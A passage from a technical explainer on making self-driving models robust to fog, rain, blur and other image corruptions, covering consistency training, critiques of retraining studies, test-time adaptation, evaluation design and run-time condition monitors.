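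Extra inputs can also bring new faults. UniAD uses readings of the car's own motion. When Fang and colleagues added position errors of about 1 metre and heading errors of about 2 degrees to these readings, and motion blur to the images, the collision rate rose to 1.30%, higher than in the strongest snow. *PriorEye* (2026) gives the planner stored views of the place where the car is driving. Dirt on the lens cannot damage these views, though they cannot show pedestrians who were not there when the views were recorded. The paper reports that the planner lost less performance when the researchers added synthetic fingerprints and handprints to the camera images.

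### Two ways to train on transformed images

A developer who finds that fog changes a model's output can use foggy images in training. The simpler way is to add each transformed image with its original label. Write $a = f(x) - y$ for the model's error on the clear frame and $b = f(t(x)) - y$ for its error on the foggy copy. The training program then lowers $a^2 + b^2$, which equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)^2.$$

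The difference $a - b$ equals $f(x) - f(t(x))$, so training on both images already penalises a model for changing its output.

The other way, consistency training, makes the penalty explicit:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 + \mu\,\bigl(f(t(x_i)) - f(x_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The first term trains the model to match the human driver's steering angle on the clear frame. The second trains it to give the same output on the foggy copy as on the clear frame, and $\mu$ sets the weight of this second term.

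Suppose the human steered at 4 degrees and the network outputs 5 degrees in clear air and 9 in fog. With $\mu = 0.5$, the loss for this pair is $1 + 0.5 \times 16 = 9$. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the output in fog, which is the intended effect, but also by making the output in clear air worse. If the clear-air output rises from 5 to 5.5 degrees, the loss falls to $2.25 + 0.5 \times 12.25 \approx 8.4$. To prevent this, developers can treat the clear-air output as a fixed target when they calculate the penalty.

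The penalty doesn't use the label $y$, so developers can also apply it to frames without a recorded steering angle. It cannot replace the labelled term, because a network that always returns zero has no penalty. A large $\mu$ discourages the network from using anything that fog hides, even when the air is clear. If a distant lane marking disappears in fog, the network can make the two outputs agree by ignoring the marking in all conditions, but the car then reacts later to bends in good weather.

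Both methods rely on the invariance being true. If the transformation changes the right answer, as a large sideways shift of the image does, they train the model to give a wrong answer. For an equivariance, the penalty has to compare the output for the transformed input with the transformed original output. For mirrored road images, the penalty becomes $\bigl(f(t(x_i)) + f(x_i)\bigr)^2$.

Adding transformed images usually makes the training set larger, which could by itself explain an improvement. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) controlled for this in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one digit classifier on $k$ images. For a second, they replaced some of those images with transformed copies of images that remained, keeping the total at $k$. The second classifier did better for each of five transformations, including rotation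 and shifting.

The evidence is limited. Chen and colleagues report tests of statistical significance but not accuracies, so the size of the gain is unknown. The combination of training-set size and share of transformed images in their reported results also varies across transformations. If they tried many combinations and chose the best, some of the significant results could be due to chance. The training set had only 1,500 images for four of the five transformations, and transformed copies may add less when there are many real images.

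### Retraining in the early driving studies

Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, one of their three steering networks. They made foggy and rainy versions of the frames from one test drive and added a random 66% of these images to the original training data. They then tested the network on the remaining 34% and on the unaltered versions of those images.

| Test images | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
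|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The fog error fell by 44% and the rain error by 46%, but the random split makes both results hard to interpret. Each image had a 66% chance of being selected for retraining, so about 88% of the test images had at least one immediate neighbour in the retraining data with the same weather effect ($1 - 0.34^2 \approx 0.88$). Neighbouring images show nearly identical views, so the network could do well by learning this particular stretch of road.

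After retraining, Epoch's error was lower in rain than on the unaltered frames, even though rain makes the road harder to see. The network may have learned the steering angles for that drive from the rainy and foggy copies and recognised those copies best. Retraining another copy of Epoch on the unaltered versions of the same frames would show how much of the gain came from training on that road and how much from training on the weather. The slight improvement on unaltered frames may also come from having learned that drive, so it does not show that accuracy in clear weather would hold up on a different road.

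Pei and colleagues also retrained digit classifiers on images that DeepXplore had generated, and accuracy rose by 1 to 3%. They did not show that retraining improves a driving model.

### Whether the gains carry over

A linear model shows how a repair can work perfectly for one transformation and not at all for a similar one. Let $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ are the pixel values. As with a single unit in a network's first layer, adding $\delta$ to every pixel changes the output by $\delta \sum_i w_i$, so the consistency penalty is

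$$\mu\,\delta^2 \Bigl(\sum_i w_i\Bigr)^2.$$

Training a linear steering model on images with shifted brightness can make its weights add up to zero. Its output then stays the same under any uniform brightness shift, even one much larger than those used in training, as long as no pixel reaches black or white. But if dimmer light halves every pixel value, the output also halves, so a model that correctly steered 10 degrees on a bend in full light would steer only 5. Driving networks are not linear, and their gains from such training may extend further than a linear model's, but a developer has to measure how far.

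*RoCA* (2025) describes a method that adds a term to the training loss. With this method, SparseDrive-S, a smaller version of SparseDrive, had a lower collision rate in two conditions absent from training. Under motion blur, the rate fell from 0.369% to 0.208% without any adaptation to blurred images. In low light, it fell only from 0.145% to 0.129%.

Training directly on labelled, degraded images had mixed results. Under motion blur, the collision rate fell to 0.118%. In low light, the average distance from the human path shrank from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, but the collision rate rose from 0.145% to 0.228%. On about 6,000 frames, that is roughly 14 collisions instead of 9, a difference that could be chance. It is still a reason to check safety separately, since a planner can follow the human path more closely on average without avoiding more collisions.

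Fang and colleagues studied another kind of repair, test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use and needs no labels. Their method changes about 0.1% of the weights. It makes the model's detections more confident and compares the car's actual position with the one an earlier plan predicted. It keeps an adjustment only if the two get closer.

Adaptation recovered part of the lost performance. In snow, it removed on average 26% of the added distance error and 20% of the added collision rate. UniAD's collision rate in snow fell from 0.97% to 0.84%, still about three times its rate on unchanged images. Adaptation did not reduce performance on unchanged images, where the average distance error fell by 1.9% and the collision rate by 3.4%.

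These results may be too favourable. In a recording, where the car went depends on the human driver, so the method in effect receives the human's steering as a slightly delayed label. When the model is driving, the car mostly goes where the model planned, so a bad plan can appear correct. In the closed-loop tests, adaptation raised the driving score of all five models under noise. But where the team had several configurations of a model, they reported the one that scored highest after adaptation, which favours the method. TCP-traj scored higher with noise and adaptation (56.0) than on unchanged images without adaptation (54.6), probably partly because of chance or the choice of configuration.

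Moving a driving model to a new city can increase its errors more than many weather filters do. The team trained SparseDrive only on drives from Boston and tested it on unaltered images from three parts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Its average distance error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. Adding synthetic fog to the Boston training images would not prepare a planner for driving on the left.

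Yan and colleagues trained a vision-language model on multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, first in normal weather and then in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. Its answers improved on test questions about visibility, the positions of objects and the safest action. The training and test scenes came from different recordings, which avoids the problem of neighbouring frames in Tian and colleagues' experiment. But all the recordings belong to one dataset, K-Radar, and some of the gain may come from practice with the question format. The result supports training on real bad weather, but it does not show that synthetic fog would have worked as well, or that better answers lead to better driving, which Yan and colleagues do not claim.

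### Why a training transformation is no longer an independent test

Before retraining, a high error in synthetic fog is some evidence that a network will also struggle in real fog, because both reduce contrast. After retraining on synthetic fog, the network's error there is weaker evidence of how it will perform in real fog. Its violation rate on the synthetic filter may fall because it has learned to find lanes in low contrast, which would help on a real foggy road, or because it has learned to undo one filter that always adds the same shade of grey, which would not.

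The same thing can happen without any foggy images in the training set. If a team trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest violations in synthetic fog, it has used the fog test to develop the model. The released version will probably have a higher violation rate on new frames, because its low rate on the test frames was partly luck.

An independent test needs roads and transformations that were not used to train or choose the model. The team can set aside whole drives, rather than random frames, and at least one transformation. It can then use four measurements to distinguish between the possible explanations for an improvement.

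| Roads | Fog effect | What a lower error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Used in training | The network fits its training data |
| New | Used in training | It handles this filter on other roads |
| New | Made by a different method | It may handle low contrast more generally |
| New | Real fog | It handles the fog that cars actually meet |

Tian and colleagues' retraining experiment covers only the first row. The third row is informative only if the two methods differ in more than their settings, since two versions of one filter may share the same flaws. Also measuring the error on new roads in clear weather would show whether retraining increased it.

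### Detecting bad conditions and slowing down

Training cannot recover what fog hides completely. The alternative is a run-time monitor, software that recognises when conditions are too bad for the driving model and makes the car slow down or stop. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a system meant to do part of this.

The right response depends on how far ahead the car can reliably detect an obstacle. If that distance is $d$, the car takes $T$ seconds to react, and it brakes at a deceleration $c$, its speed $v$ should satisfy

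$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2c} \le d.$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking of 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, a car can stop within a detection distance of 40 metres from speeds of up to 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h. If the distance halves to 20 metres, the limit is about 39 km/h. So the car may only need to slow down, which is safer than stopping in its lane in dense fog, where it may be hit from behind. A monitor that estimates the detection distance is therefore more useful than one that only reports fog.

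Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured how well changes in Alpamayo R1's explanations could flag plans that deviate by more than their 5-metre threshold. An alarm was any difference, even of one word, between the explanations for the original and altered images.

| Change | Deviating plans caught | False alarms when the plan did not deviate | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% | 81.9% |
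| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% | 84.1% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 63.5% | 12.8% | 84.2% |
| Severe noise | 63.3% | 27.1% | 84.9% |

In heavy fog, the alarm caught 566 of about 944 deviating plans and missed 378. It also sounded for 107 plans that had not deviated much. It worked best in light fog, where an alarm was least necessary.

The last column depends on how common deviating plans are, and in this experiment they were very common. If only 1% of plans deviated and the other rates in heavy fog stayed the same, 10,000 checks would include 100 deviating plans. The alarm would catch 60 of them but also sound for about 1,010 of the other plans, so only about 6% of alarms would be correct. A car that slowed down at every alarm would brake often, and usually without need.

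This alarm could not run in a car as it stands, because it needs a clear copy of the scene, and a camera in fog captures only the foggy one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead. The model would also have to be much faster, since it took 8 to 15 seconds to process each scene on a powerful processor.

Another option is to ask a vision-language model about the weather. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o identified the type of weather corruption in 57% of cases and the smaller Qwen2-VL in 77%, but models seldom mentioned the corruption unless the question did. When the question named it, GPT-4o's accuracy on driving questions fell by 9 percentage points in fog and 13 in darkness. Some models then replied that they could not tell. The benchmark marks this reply wrong, although it may be the right answer for a car in thick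 fog.

An invariance test can also serve as a monitor while the car is driving. The car's software makes a slightly darker or noisier copy of the current frame and runs the model on both. If the two plans differ a lot, the model is probably close to the limit of what it can handle, and the car can slow down. This method doesn't need a clear copy of the frame, but it at least doubles the computation, and developers would have to measure how often it misses problems or raises false alarms in real weather. It would also give no warning for a model that ignores its cameras, because the two plans would always match.
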